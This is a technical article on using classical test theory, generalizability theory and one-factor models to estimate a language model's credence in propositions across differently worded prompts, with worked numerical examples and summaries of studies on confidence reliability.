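# Item response and factor models of a language model's credence across prompts

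## Confidence that changes with the prompt, and the proposal to measure what is shared

Factor analysis and item response theory are statistical methods for estimating something that can't be observed directly, such as a person's arithmetic ability, from answers to many questions that each reflect it imperfectly. Psychologists and educational testers developed them for people, but researchers now also apply them to large language models, the text-trained neural networks behind chatbots. One use is to estimate how confident a model is that a statement is true. Prompting a model for its confidence produces a number, but that number depends on how the question is asked.

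Take the statement that Lake Baikal holds more water than the five Great Lakes of North America combined. A researcher puts it to one model four times, in four fresh conversations. To a request for the probability that it is true, as a percentage, the model answers 90%. To a request for a rating from 1 (almost certainly false) to 5 (almost certainly true), it answers 4. To a plain yes-or-no question it answers yes. Then the researcher offers a bet that gains one point if the statement is true and loses three if it is false, and the model declines. (These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the table further down.)

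If the five ratings divide the range from 0 to 1 equally, a 4 covers .6 to .8. A yes suggests a probability above .5. The bet has an expected gain of p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points, which is positive only when p exceeds .75, so an agent that cares about expected points and declines must put the probability at .75 or lower. Any probability from .6 to .75 is consistent with all of the last three answers, but 90% is not.

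A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Philosophers usually mean more by the word than a number. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, treat credences as mental states and hold that language models plausibly have them but that the evidence is inconclusive. A *prompt template* is a fixed wording and answer format used with different propositions. The *answer format* is the kind of answer requested, such as a percentage, a rating, yes or no, or a bet. The four Baikal templates differ in answer format, but templates can also differ only in wording.

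In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026), reported confidence depended more on how the prompt asked for confidence than on how it asked for the answer. The paper separately varied the request for an answer ("Answer the question with minimal words", for example) and the request for confidence. The confidence requests included a probability from 0.0 to 1.0, a percentage, a number from 0 to 10, and a choice among thirteen phrases running from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain". Rewording the request for an answer moved the reported confidence by a standard deviation of about .014 on average, and changing the request for confidence moved it by about .087.

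A model that reported 95% for everything would show no movement at all, so even if .087 seems small, it doesn't show that a model's confidence is consistent. Real models come close to this extreme. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found that in each of six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the three most common values made up 78 to 92% of all answers on the usual scale from 0 to 100. One should therefore also check whether two templates rank the same propositions highest and lowest. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports that in five small Qwen2.5 models, percentages, five verbal labels and answer-or-pass decisions barely correlated, and that the models passed 26.8% of the time even when they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

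Comparisons of this kind work better in *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale with no floor or ceiling. A probability of .50 has log-odds of 0, .90 has 2.20 and .99 has 4.60. If a template inflates confidence by one unit of log-odds, it turns .50 into .73 and .90 into .96, so the same shift looks large in the middle of the probability scale and small near the top. An answer of exactly 100% has infinite log-odds, so the analyst first has to replace it with something like 99.9%. Such answers can be common. In Dai and Wang's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions.

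### Stated confidence and token probability

All four Baikal answers are text the model wrote. Before it writes each token (a word or a piece of a word), a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and one can look at those probabilities too. Keeling and Street illustrate the ways to measure a model's confidence with the proposition that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. One can ask the model how confident it is and take its reply of 75% at face value. One can ask 100 times who directed the film and count how often the answer is Fincher. Or one can ask "True or False?" and read off the probability that the model assigns to the token "True".

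*Stated confidence* is the confidence a model reports when asked, and *token confidence* is a probability read from its output distribution. The two can differ. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer questions, state their confidence, and later decide whether to stand by each answer or withhold it. Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token confidence was better at predicting correctness, ranking a right answer above a wrong one 62 to 80% of the time, compared with 53 to 65% for stated confidence on a ten-class scale. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the correlation between the two generally rises with size among base models, which have learned only to predict text, and falls with size among models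 trained further to follow instructions.

Token confidence also changes with the prompt, even though it involves no act of reporting. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Across five open models and four question sets, the mean token score of the same answers was .149 after a bare question and .732 after the prompt that asked for a guess and its probability. The answers' ranking by score changed too, so the difference is more than a rescaling. It would be a mistake to assume beforehand that token confidence measures the same thing as stated confidence.

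### One credence, several indicators

The rest of the analysis takes up the proposal that each of the four Baikal answers is an *indicator* of the model's credence, not the credence itself. An indicator is an observed response taken as evidence of a hidden quantity, and each has its own bias and noise. The hidden quantity is a *latent variable*, which a statistical model posits to explain why the indicators vary together. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) puts the idea in this form and tests it with sixteen prompts. It considers a model that gives an event a probability of 60% but refuses a bet on it at 2:1, a bet worth taking for anyone whose credence exceeds one third. The refusal might mean that the model has no coherent belief about the event, but it might equally come from a belief that the bet prompt reflects with a consistent distortion.

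In its simplest form the proposal reads, with every term in log-odds:

answer = credence + bias of the template + noise

Repeating a template averages out the noise (how much there is determines what psychologists call reliability) and leaves the bias in place. Applied to Lake Baikal alone, the equation settles very little. Perhaps the credence is .70 and the percentage template adds 1.35, which gives .90. Perhaps the credence is .90, and the rating and bet templates pull downward. Or the 90% was a fluke. To choose among these stories one needs many propositions under the same templates, set out like this:

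| Proposition | Percentage | Rating (1–5) | Yes or no | Bet (gain 1, lose 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | 99% | 5 | yes | accepts |
| Lake Baikal holds more water than the Great Lakes combined | 90% | 4 | yes | declines |
| Venus takes longer than Mercury to turn once on its axis | 80% | 3 | yes | declines |
| Sweden has more islands than Norway | 60% | 2 | no | declines |
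| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | 3% | 1 | no | declines |

The data form a table for a single model, with a row for each proposition and a column for each prompt template. Each cell holds the model's confidence in the proposition, in whatever form the template elicits it. Propositions correspond to the people taking a psychological test, and templates correspond to the test questions. If people who score high on one anxiety question tend to score high on the others, a psychologist infers that the people differ in anxiety. Here, the propositions differ in how probable the model takes them to be. The latent variable therefore has a separate value for each proposition, rather than a single value for the model as a whole. The table does not record whether the propositions are true, because a model can have a definite credence in a false proposition.

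The columns disagree about level but rise and fall together. Subtracting 1.35 from the log-odds of every percentage gives probabilities of .96, .70, .51, .28 and .01, which fit every rating, every yes-or-no answer and every bet, though real data are never this tidy. This fit is evidence that the percentage template has a constant bias relative to the other three, and the Baikal row alone could not have provided it. The data would fit equally well if the percentages were left alone and the other three templates were all taken to be 1.35 too low. Comparing columns shows the distance between templates, but not which of them, if any, matches the credence itself.

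The proposal could also fail completely. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that a stated probability may be just text, unconnected to anything else the model says or decides. If so, the percentage column would not rise and fall with the others. A fair test needs a separate conversation for each cell, because otherwise the model can read its earlier answer and match it. Yamin and colleagues elicited beliefs and decisions in separate contexts for a similar reason.

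An indicator can also be almost unrelated to credence, which is a different problem from steady bias or ordinary noise. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) asked GPT-4o for fair betting odds on its own answers. GPT-4o gave 1:1 odds, equivalent to a probability of .5, in 55% of cases, although 40% of its confidence scores were 95 or more. With a shorter version of the question, the share of 1:1 odds rose to 81%. The paper concluded that GPT-4o appeared to misunderstand betting odds. Such answers carry almost no information about credence, so a sensible method should give them little weight.

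### The same equations with other rows and columns

Item response theory already has an established use in the evaluation of language models, and it is easy to confuse with this one, because the equations are the same. In the usual arrangement the models are the examinees and the questions of a benchmark, a standard test set, are the items. The largest such study of safety tests is by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, who ran 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 questions between them and scored each response 1 if it was the kind the benchmark rewards and 0 otherwise. Their equation for a single question is

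P(score of 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the question separates models on either side of b. With a = 2 and b = 0.5, a model at θ = 1 answers correctly with probability .73 and a model at θ = 0 with probability .27. If a is 0.5, the probabilities are .56 and .44, so the question barely separates the two models.

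Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated one ability per model on each benchmark and then factor-analysed the eight abilities, using the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly. Three factors explained 77%. The researchers named these refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm after looking at which benchmarks grouped together, as they explain in a 2026 post also titled *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. Benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests sat at one end of the first factor, and a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful sat at the other. These opposing results would partly cancel out in an average "safety score".

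The three factors describe how models differ from one another, so they don't show that a given model has three safety traits inside it. A collection of identical models would yield no factors, whatever went on inside each. The result also has no bearing on whether one model's answers about Lake Baikal express one credence, because that question is about variation within a single model.

PromptEval, introduced by Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, comes closer because it crosses prompt templates with questions for one model at a time. Accuracy on a benchmark can vary widely with the template, and running every template on every question takes a lot of computation. PromptEval therefore runs a small sample of template-question pairs and predicts the rest by fitting P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β))), where θ now belongs to the template and β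 to the question. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it estimated the spread of accuracy over 100 templates with about as much computation as running two. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues used those templates to study 15 open models.

Unlike the cells of the Baikal table, PromptEval's cells record whether an answer was right. A right answer counts the same whether the model barely favored it or was sure of it. The term in the equation closest to a credence is β, which stays the same as the template changes, but β depends on both what the model believes and what is true.

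| Use | Rows | Columns | Cell | What the latent quantities describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence across prompts | Propositions | Prompt templates | One model's confidence | How probable the model takes each proposition to be |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Models | Benchmark questions | Rewarded response or not | How models differ in safety behaviour |
| Maia Polo and colleagues | Prompt templates | Benchmark questions | One model's answer, right or wrong | How well each template works and how hard each question is |

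The first step in analyzing the table of propositions and templates is to test whether a single factor (another word for a latent variable) fits, meaning that one number per proposition explains how the answers to different templates rise and fall together. If it does, the loadings, which measure how strongly each template's answer changes with the factor, should show which prompts are good evidence of that number and which are nearly worthless. If the answers require two or more numbers per proposition, researchers have to interpret the extra ones. These might reflect only a habit of saying yes or a reluctance to bet, or they might mean that the model has no single credence in the proposition to measure.

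## Classical test theory: true score, prompt error and reliability

Classical test theory is the oldest statistical treatment of fallible measurement in psychology, and it starts from almost the same equation as the Lake Baikal example. For proposition i and template j, with everything in log-odds,

X_ij = T_i + s_j + e_ij

Here X is the model's answer, s is the template's constant shift, and e is an error that averages zero. T is what classical test theory calls the *true score*, and it replaces the credence in the earlier equation. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick's *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (1968), which gave the theory its standard form, defines a true score as the expected value of the observed score over imagined repetitions of the measurement. The name is misleading because this definition doesn't mention the attribute that the test is meant to measure. The error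 is the observed score minus this expected value, so it averages zero by definition.

With credences, the imagined repetitions run over repeated answers and over the templates a researcher might have used, so any bias common to those templates becomes part of T. Suppose the model's credence about Lake Baikal is .70, which is 0.85 in log-odds, and every template adds 0.6. The true score is then 1.45, or .81, and an average over more templates will settle on .81. The shifts s_j cover only the differences between templates. By convention they average zero, so each template is measured from the average of all the templates. The theory therefore doesn't require an answer to the question the Baikal table left open, whether the percentages were 1.35 too high or the other answers 1.35 too low.

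### What a plain average assumes

How to combine the templates depends on how alike they are. *Parallel* templates have the same true score for every proposition and the same error variance. *Tau-equivalent* templates (tau is the usual symbol for true score) also have the same true scores, but their error variances can differ. If their true scores differ by a constant, the templates are *essentially tau-equivalent*. *Congeneric* templates only need true scores that are linear functions of one another, so their loadings can differ.

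A researcher who averages five log-odds treats the templates as parallel apart from their shifts. If they are only tau-equivalent, the average still centers on the true score, but equal weights can waste information. Suppose a percentage template has an error variance of 0.5 and a bet template has 4.5. Their average has an error variance of (0.5 + 4.5)/4 = 1.25, so the researcher would do better to use the percentage template alone. Unequal loadings can also bias the average. GPT-4o's betting odds were 1:1 on most questions and barely respond to the proposition, so averaging them in pulls every estimate toward .5.

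### Reliability and the number of templates

Across propositions, the answers to one template have variance σ_T² + σ_E², where σ_T² is the variance of the true scores and σ_E² that of the errors. The template's shift is a constant and adds nothing. Reliability is the true-score share:

ρ = σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_E²)

T cannot be observed directly, but a second parallel template is enough to estimate ρ. If the two templates' errors are independent, their answers covary only because of T, and the covariance equals σ_T². Dividing this covariance by the variance of either template's answers gives their correlation, which equals ρ. If two such templates correlate at .5, half the variance in each is true-score variance.

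Averaging k templates leaves σ_T² alone and cuts the error variance to σ_E²/k. Putting that into the definition and rearranging gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Five templates with a mean correlation of .5 have a reliability of 2.5/3 = .83, and ten have 5/5.5 = .91.

Cronbach's alpha gets to the same place from the raw table. Add up the k answers to each proposition. The variance of these sums consists of the k template variances plus the covariances between templates. As long as the errors are independent, the covariances have no source other than T, so their average estimates σ_T². The true-score part of the sum has variance k²σ_T², and dividing this by the whole variance of the sum gives

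α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the template variances / variance of the sum)

With σ_T² and σ_E² both equal to 1, each of five templates has a variance of 2, and these variances add up to 10. The variance of the summed score is 25 + 5 = 30, so α = 5/4 × (1 − 10/30) = .83. Alpha equals the reliability if the templates are essentially tau-equivalent and their errors are independent. Unequal loadings make alpha too low, and errors shared by several templates can make it too high. Lin (2027) warns in *From Prompts to Constructs* that a language model's tendency to agree can inflate alpha in this way on psychological questionnaires.

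The standard error is more useful than alpha for judging a single proposition. An average of five templates, each with an error variance of 1, has a standard error of √(1/5) = 0.45 in log-odds. If the average log-odds for the Lake Baikal proposition is 0.85, one standard error either way covers probabilities from .60 to .79, which is a wide range for a measure with a reliability of .83.

### The same templates with different propositions

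Suppose the researcher keeps the same model and templates but switches to propositions that are about equally doubtful for the model, such as the one about the islands of Sweden and Norway. The true-score variance falls from 1 to 0.25 while the error variance stays at 1, so the correlation between two templates drops from .50 to .25/1.25 = .20, and the reliability of five templates drops from .83 to .25/(.25 + .20) = .56. The standard error is still 0.45, so each estimate is as precise as before. Reliability falls because the propositions differ less from one another, which psychometricians call *range restriction*. Conversely, adding obvious truths and falsehoods until the true-score variance reaches 9 would raise the reliability to .98.

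Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that a reliability coefficient can be a poor guide to the accuracy of a language model that marks texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 210 short science answers for ten elements each. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, KR-20 (the version of alpha for yes-or-no data) was .5223 for Haiku's verdicts and .5231 for the correct ones, which Zhu knew from having constructed the answers. An error-free marker would therefore have had almost the same reliability as Haiku, which was wrong on 4.72% of elements. In a simulation with the error rate held at 4.72%, Zhu varied only how much the answers differed in quality, and KR-20 ranged from .01 to .68. KR-20 was also nearly the same for a marker with a 10% error rate on answers that varied less in quality (.451) and one with a 20% error rate on answers that varied more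 (.457).

Haiku's verdicts and the correct verdicts gave nearly the same KR-20 partly by luck. Independent errors at Haiku's rates would have lowered KR-20 to .470 on average, but Haiku's errors clustered within answers. The formula counts a mistake repeated across one answer's checklist as a property of that answer. Alpha would rise in the same way if several prompt templates led the model to misread the same proposition.

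Zhu's columns are checklist elements rather than prompts, but the same calculation applies to prompts. A low alpha for a model's confidences could mean that the prompts are noisy, that the propositions are too similar, or that the model barely distinguishes between them, as with the models in Dai and Wang's study that gave one of three numbers for most of their answers. Because a low alpha can have any of these causes, a fixed cutoff is hard to defend. Zhu criticizes a study by Choi and colleagues for treating a reliability below .7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge. Anyone applying a similar cutoff to credences would also need to report the true-score variance.

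### Wording error and sampling error

The error e has so far been a single lump. *Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, splits it by source. Each condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the wording or the occasion, is a *facet*, and the researcher varies the facets deliberately to see how much variance each contributes. For repetition r of template j on proposition i,

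X_ijr = T_i + s_j + d_ij + e_ijr

The new term d_ij is the interaction between template and proposition. For example, a template that asks how "likely" a claim is might raise the model's confidence in forecasts but not in claims about geography. The term e now contains only the variation between repeated answers to an identical prompt, which arises because language models usually pick tokens partly at random.

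Suppose the true-score variance is 1 and the earlier error variance of 1 consists of 0.6 from the interaction and 0.4 from sampling. Adding repetitions reduces only the sampling part, while adding wordings reduces both.

| Design | Error variance of the average | Reliability across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, asked once | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.00 | .50 |
| One wording, asked five times | 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68 | .60 |
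| One wording, asked without limit | 0.60 | .63 |
| Five wordings, each asked once | (0.6 + 0.4)/5 = 0.20 | .83 |

The second design takes as much compute as the last and achieves far less. It can also seem more reliable than it is, because the wording's particular effect on each proposition recurs in the second run and is counted as true score. Two runs of the same wording would therefore correlate at (1 + 0.6)/2 = .80. With sampling switched off, the correlation would be 1. In a pilot of this kind, Zhu found that the judge's scores didn't change between two runs, and points out that the coefficient would have been 1.000 however bad the judge was.

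These reliabilities measure how well the answers separate propositions from one another. For a claim about level, such as that the model's credence exceeds .8, the shifts s_j also count as error. If the shifts have a variance of 0.3, the coefficient for five wordings falls from .83 to 1/(1 + 0.20 + 0.06) = .79. Generalizability theory calls the first coefficient relative and the second absolute.

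Five wordings may also be too few to estimate the wording variance. Zhu simulated studies of a judge that was perfectly consistent within each phrasing, with 210 responses and three phrasings per study. The absolute coefficient averaged .865, but the middle 90% of values ranged from .667 to .988.

Published measurements of confidence rarely include both facets. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a correlation of .63 between a model's stated confidences in two runs. This is a retest correlation, and it may count wording effects as part of the true score. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) changed the wording but held the answers fixed. Switching between equivalent prompts changed the model's confidence by .043 to .084 on average and moved between 4.0% and 9.1% of answers across a threshold of .8. An average absolute change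 can't show whether a prompt shifted confidence equally for all answers (s) or differently from answer to answer (d).

The cleanest comparison of the two facets uses correctness instead of confidence. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, gave four models up to 150 questions from each of three benchmarks, in seven equivalent wordings with five samples per wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% across wordings and 6.6% within a wording. In the exception, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, so correctness could hardly vary.

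Changing the answer format can matter much more. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, measured eight models' preferences about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or a loss of memory, with five instruments, including forced choices, exchange rates and thresholds on a scale of intensity. Three models returned too few usable scores for the main analysis. In the other five, 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's came from the combination of model, instrument and outcome, and only 12.4% would remain if the instrument changed. The reliability of a model's profile across the five instruments was .348. Hung estimates that reaching .80 would take about 38 instruments. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same number, since .348 for five instruments implies about .10 for one. These figures don't transfer to credences, because preferences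 about shutdown may well be less settled than beliefs about geography, but they show that a measure based on a handful of formats can be unreliable.

Prompt wording is not always the largest source of error. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) studied 16 models that rated school lessons, treating the prompts as a random sample from a wider population. The choice of model and prompt together reliably accounted for only 15% of the mismatch between the ratings and how much the pupils learned. Most of the error was common to the models, and averaging over more wordings would not have removed it.

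### Incoherence that survives rewording

Separating noise from what persists also helps with a different question, whether a model's probabilities fit together. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on the law of total probability, which ties the probability of X to its probability under each state z of some unknown:

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z)

In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and one of them may be careful or careless. On the evidence given, that source is careful with probability .258. The plant closes with probability .114 if the source is careful and .374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is .258 × .114 + .742 × .374 = .307. Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation, then compared the direct answer for the overall probability with the value calculated from the other answers. The difference between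 the two in log-odds is the *residual*. If a model gave the correct value for every part but answered .40 to the direct question, its residual would be 0.41.

A residual could come from unstable answers or from judgments that really conflict. Potash therefore asked some items in three wordings ("How likely is it that...", for example) and modeled the residual of item i under wording k as r_ik = μ_i + e_ik. The variance of r across the three wordings, averaged over items, estimates the noise variance σ². The mean of three noisy residuals still contains noise with a variance of σ²/3, which Potash subtracts:

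persistent residual² = average over items of (mean residual of the item)² − σ²/3

In classical test theory terms, μ_i is the true score of the residual, and the formula estimates its typical size. If the subtraction gives a negative number, Potash sets the result to zero.

Without this correction, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash look identical, with a mean absolute residual of 0.26 each and similar noise (0.53 and 0.50). But GLM's persistent residual is 0.11 and Gemini's is 0.28. GLM's squared item means average about 0.106, and noise accounts for 0.53²/3 = 0.094 of that. Gemini's average about 0.162, of which noise accounts for 0.083, or roughly half. Averaging over rephrased prompts should therefore remove most of GLM's incoherence but would leave much of Gemini's. The 95% intervals are wide, at 0 to 0.25 for GLM and 0.10 to 0.40 for Gemini, so we can conclude that Gemini has some persistent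 incoherence, but not that it has more than GLM.

Potash's "rewording noise" also contains sampling noise, because the study asked each wording only once. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticizes single-sample designs because they make prompts look more influential than they are. Mixing the two kinds of noise hardly affects the persistent residual, since both vary from call to call and the subtraction removes both. It matters more that all three wordings ask for a probability in nearly the same way, because a bias from that answer format would persist across them and count toward μ.

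The same data make a large common bias toward "likely" implausible. If a template added a positive constant to every log-odds, a model's probabilities for X and for not-X would both be too high and sum to more than 1. Potash checked these sums, and the median departure from 1 was at most .02 for every model. A bias that pulls every answer toward .5 would pass this check, because it raises one of the two probabilities by as much as it lowers the other.

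### Error that depends on the answer

All the formulas above use one error variance for every proposition. Research on human confidence has made a similar assumption. Studies that grouped judgments by the objective probability of the event found people underconfident, which seemed to contradict studies that grouped judgments by stated confidence and found people overconfident. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalyzed three studies and obtained both results from the same data. They proposed that people report true judgments perturbed by random error. According to Defays (2025), in *From a Measure of Confidence to a Measure of the Level of Knowledge*, their model adds normally distributed error to the log-odds of a person's experienced confidence, and the error doesn't depend on how high that confidence is.

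Suppose true scores and errors, in log-odds, are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Among answers of .88, which is 2 in log-odds, the average true score is only 1, or .73, because an extreme answer is more likely to include an error in its own direction. The judge therefore looks overconfident when propositions are grouped by answer. Grouping them by true score makes the same judge look underconfident. Propositions with a true score of 2 get answers that average about .84, below .88, because a downward error lowers the probability more than an equal upward error raises it. A language model with perfectly calibrated true scores would show both patterns on any noisy template, so some of the overconfidence that researchers measure with a single prompt may be error variance. Human confidence is noisy enough for this to matter. Defays cites an experiment in which people rated their confidence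 twice on a six-level scale and changed their rating more than half the time.

Evidence that the error is not constant came from language models that are now several generations old. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Jian-Qiao Zhu, not the Louis Zhu of the checklist study), asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 about weather and political events, repeating each identical prompt five times. The variance of the answers was largest when their mean was near .5 and smallest near 0 and 1, an inverted U that people's judgments also show. Zhu and Griffiths explain it with the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgment in which the judge mentally draws N samples of an event with underlying probability θ and combines them with a prior of strength β centered on .5. Answers then have

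mean = (Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

variance = Nθ(1 − θ) / (N + 2β)²

With N = 10 and β = 1, an underlying probability of .90 gives an average answer of .83. The error around .83 averages zero, as classical test theory requires, so the true score is .83, not the underlying .90. Checking the answer for X against the answer for not-X would miss this kind of bias.

The inverted U rules out a constant error variance on the probability scale. It is less clear whether the variance is constant in log-odds, because that scale stretches the ends, where the variance is smallest. With the same N and β, the standard deviation of the answers falls from .13 at θ = .5 to .08 at θ = .9, but in log-odds it is roughly 0.53 and 0.57. At θ = .99 the log-odds figure drops to about 0.3, though with a much weaker prior it would rise toward the ends. So the assumption of Erev, Wallsten and Budescu might be a fair approximation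 over the middle of the range and poor for near-certain propositions, where many models also repeatedly answer exactly 100% and show no variance. A single standard error of 0.45 would then be too large for some propositions and too small for others. A researcher can find out which only by repeating the prompts at several levels of confidence.

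## The one-factor model and how to estimate a credence with it

The formulas for alpha and for the number of templates assume that every template responds equally strongly to the true score. The one-factor model drops the assumption and gives each template its own loading:

x_ij = ν_j + λ_j η_i + ε_ij

As before, x_ij is the model's answer to template j about proposition i, in log-odds. The factor η_i (eta) is a single number for proposition i that affects the answer to every template. The intercept ν_j (nu) is the average answer to template j when η is zero, and the loading λ_j (lambda) is how much the answer rises when η rises by one unit. The error ε_ij combines wording error and sampling error, and its variance ψ_j (psi) is the prompt-specific variance. This is the congeneric model. Jöreskog (1971) worked out its statistics in *Statistical Analysis of Sets of Congeneric Tests*, with parallel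 and tau-equivalent tests as special cases.

Suppose a researcher puts several hundred propositions to one model under four templates. The first asks for a percentage. The second asks how many of 100 equally well-supported statements would be true. The third asks for the probability that the statement is false, which the researcher subtracts from 100%, and the fourth asks for fair betting odds. All four answers convert to log-odds. (Yes-or-no answers and five-point ratings do not, and they need item response models.)

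In this invented example, the percentage template has an intercept of 0.70 and a loading of 1.35, and the betting template has an intercept of 0 and a loading of 0.60. For a proposition with η = 1, the expected answers are 2.05 and 0.60 in log-odds, or 89% and 65%. For one with η = −1, they are 34% and 35%. The templates nearly agree on the second proposition but differ widely on the first, which a constant shift between them could not produce.

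### Recovering the loadings from correlations

Nobody observes η, so the loadings have to come from the way the answers vary together. The intercepts are constants and contribute nothing to a covariance. The model also assumes that the errors are uncorrelated with η and with each other, which leaves only the terms in η. If φ (phi) is the variance of η across propositions, then

Cov(x_j, x_k) = λ_j λ_k φ

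Var(x_j) = λ_j² φ + ψ_j

These equations don't determine the unit, zero point or sign of η. The predicted answers stay the same if we double every η and halve every loading, add a constant to every η and adjust the intercepts to compensate, or reverse the sign of every η and every loading. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto illustrate the sign reversal with three mathematics tests, whose common factor could equally be called ability or inability. With prompts, the sign determines whether a high η means that the language model finds a proposition probable or improbable.

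An analyst therefore has to choose a scale. *Explaining Constraint Interaction* (2018) describes three conventions: set one indicator's loading to 1, set the factor's variance to 1, or make the loadings average 1. Smolin and Wilder use a version of the first. In their model, the expected answer to the prompt for a numerical probability equals the latent variable by definition, and the other prompts' loadings must be positive. An anchor template like this makes the factor's units readable, but any bias in the anchor becomes part of the scale.

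For the example, let η have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let the answers to each template have a standard deviation of 1.5. Dividing the answers by 1.5 gives standardized loadings, which are the correlations between each template and the factor. They are 0.9 for the percentage template (1.35/1.5), 0.8 for the frequency template, 0.6 for the falsity template and 0.4 for the betting template. The prompt-specific variances are whatever remains of a total of 1, so .19, .36, .64 and .84. The correlation between two templates is now just the product of their loadings:

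| | Frequency | Falsity | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | .72 | .54 | .36 |
| Frequency | | .48 | .32 |
| Falsity | | | .24 |

A researcher sees only these six correlations and must work backward. Multiplying the percentage template's correlations with two others, and dividing by the correlation between those two, cancels everything except the percentage loading:

λ₁² = r₁₂ r₁₃ / r₂₃ = (.72 × .54)/.48 = .81

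So λ₁ is 0.9, and the others follow by division (.72/.9 = .8, and so on).

Estimating the loadings takes at least three templates. With only two, a correlation of .72 could come from loadings of .9 and .8 or from .96 and .75. Three templates supply three correlations for three unknown loadings, so the model reproduces the data perfectly whether or not it is true. It can fail only by producing an impossible estimate. For example, if r₂₃ had been .30, λ₁² would have been 1.30, which implies a negative error variance. Four templates supply six correlations for four loadings, and the two spare correlations provide a test. The squared percentage loading can be calculated again from the falsity and betting templates as (.54 × .36)/.24, which should again equal .81.

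The spare correlations matter because errors may not be independent. If the percentage and frequency prompts both led the model to misread the same propositions, their correlation might rise from .72 to .82, and the first triad would then give λ₁² = .92. A researcher with only those two templates and the falsity template would conclude that the percentage prompt was nearly perfect. A researcher who also had the betting template could see that this estimate disagrees with the one from the triad that leaves out the frequency prompt, which is still .81.

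*Structural Analysis of Covariance and Correlation Matrices* (Jöreskog, 1978) analyzes four vocabulary tests taken by 649 people, two with generous time limits and two highly speeded. From Jöreskog's covariances, the squared loading of the first unspeeded test is .64 or .66 if the triad includes the other unspeeded test, but .53 if it includes both speeded ones. The one-factor model was rejected. A two-factor model that treated each pair of tests as parallel fitted well, with an estimated correlation of .90 between the factors. So four tests that seem to measure the same thing can fail to fit the one-factor model even when their true scores are closely related.

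In practice, software finds the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations. The Personality Project's *Constructs, Components, and Factor models* simulates 1,000 cases on four tests with true loadings of .8, .7, .6 and .5, and the estimated loadings are .83, .65, .63 and .50. Estimates from a hundred propositions would be rougher.

### When averaging makes the estimate worse

Once the loadings are known, one can calculate how reliable any combination of the templates is. For a plain sum or average, the coefficient is called *omega*:

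ω = (Σλ_j)² / ((Σλ_j)² + Σψ_j)

The loadings in the example sum to 2.7 and the prompt-specific variances to 2.03, so ω = 7.29/9.32 = .78. Alpha is slightly lower, at .76, because the loadings are unequal.

The percentage template alone has a reliability of .9² = .81. Averaging it with three other prompts makes the measure less reliable and takes four times as many queries. Adding the templates one at a time, from best to worst, gives reliabilities of .81, .84, .82 and .78. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts a gain from every additional template, but only if each is as good as those already in the average. Here the frequency prompt raises the reliability, and the other two lower it because they add more noise than information.

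Unequal weights avoid the loss. The best weight for a standardized answer is proportional to λ_j/ψ_j, which is 4.74 for the percentage template and 0.48 for the betting template. The reliability of the weighted score depends on the sum of λ_j²/ψ_j over the templates:

J = .81/.19 + .64/.36 + .36/.64 + .16/.84 = 6.79

reliability = J/(1 + J) = .87

Every template with a nonzero loading increases J, so under optimal weights even a poor template never lowers the reliability. The betting template contributes only 0.19 of the total J of 6.79, though, and leaving it out would lower the reliability by about .003.

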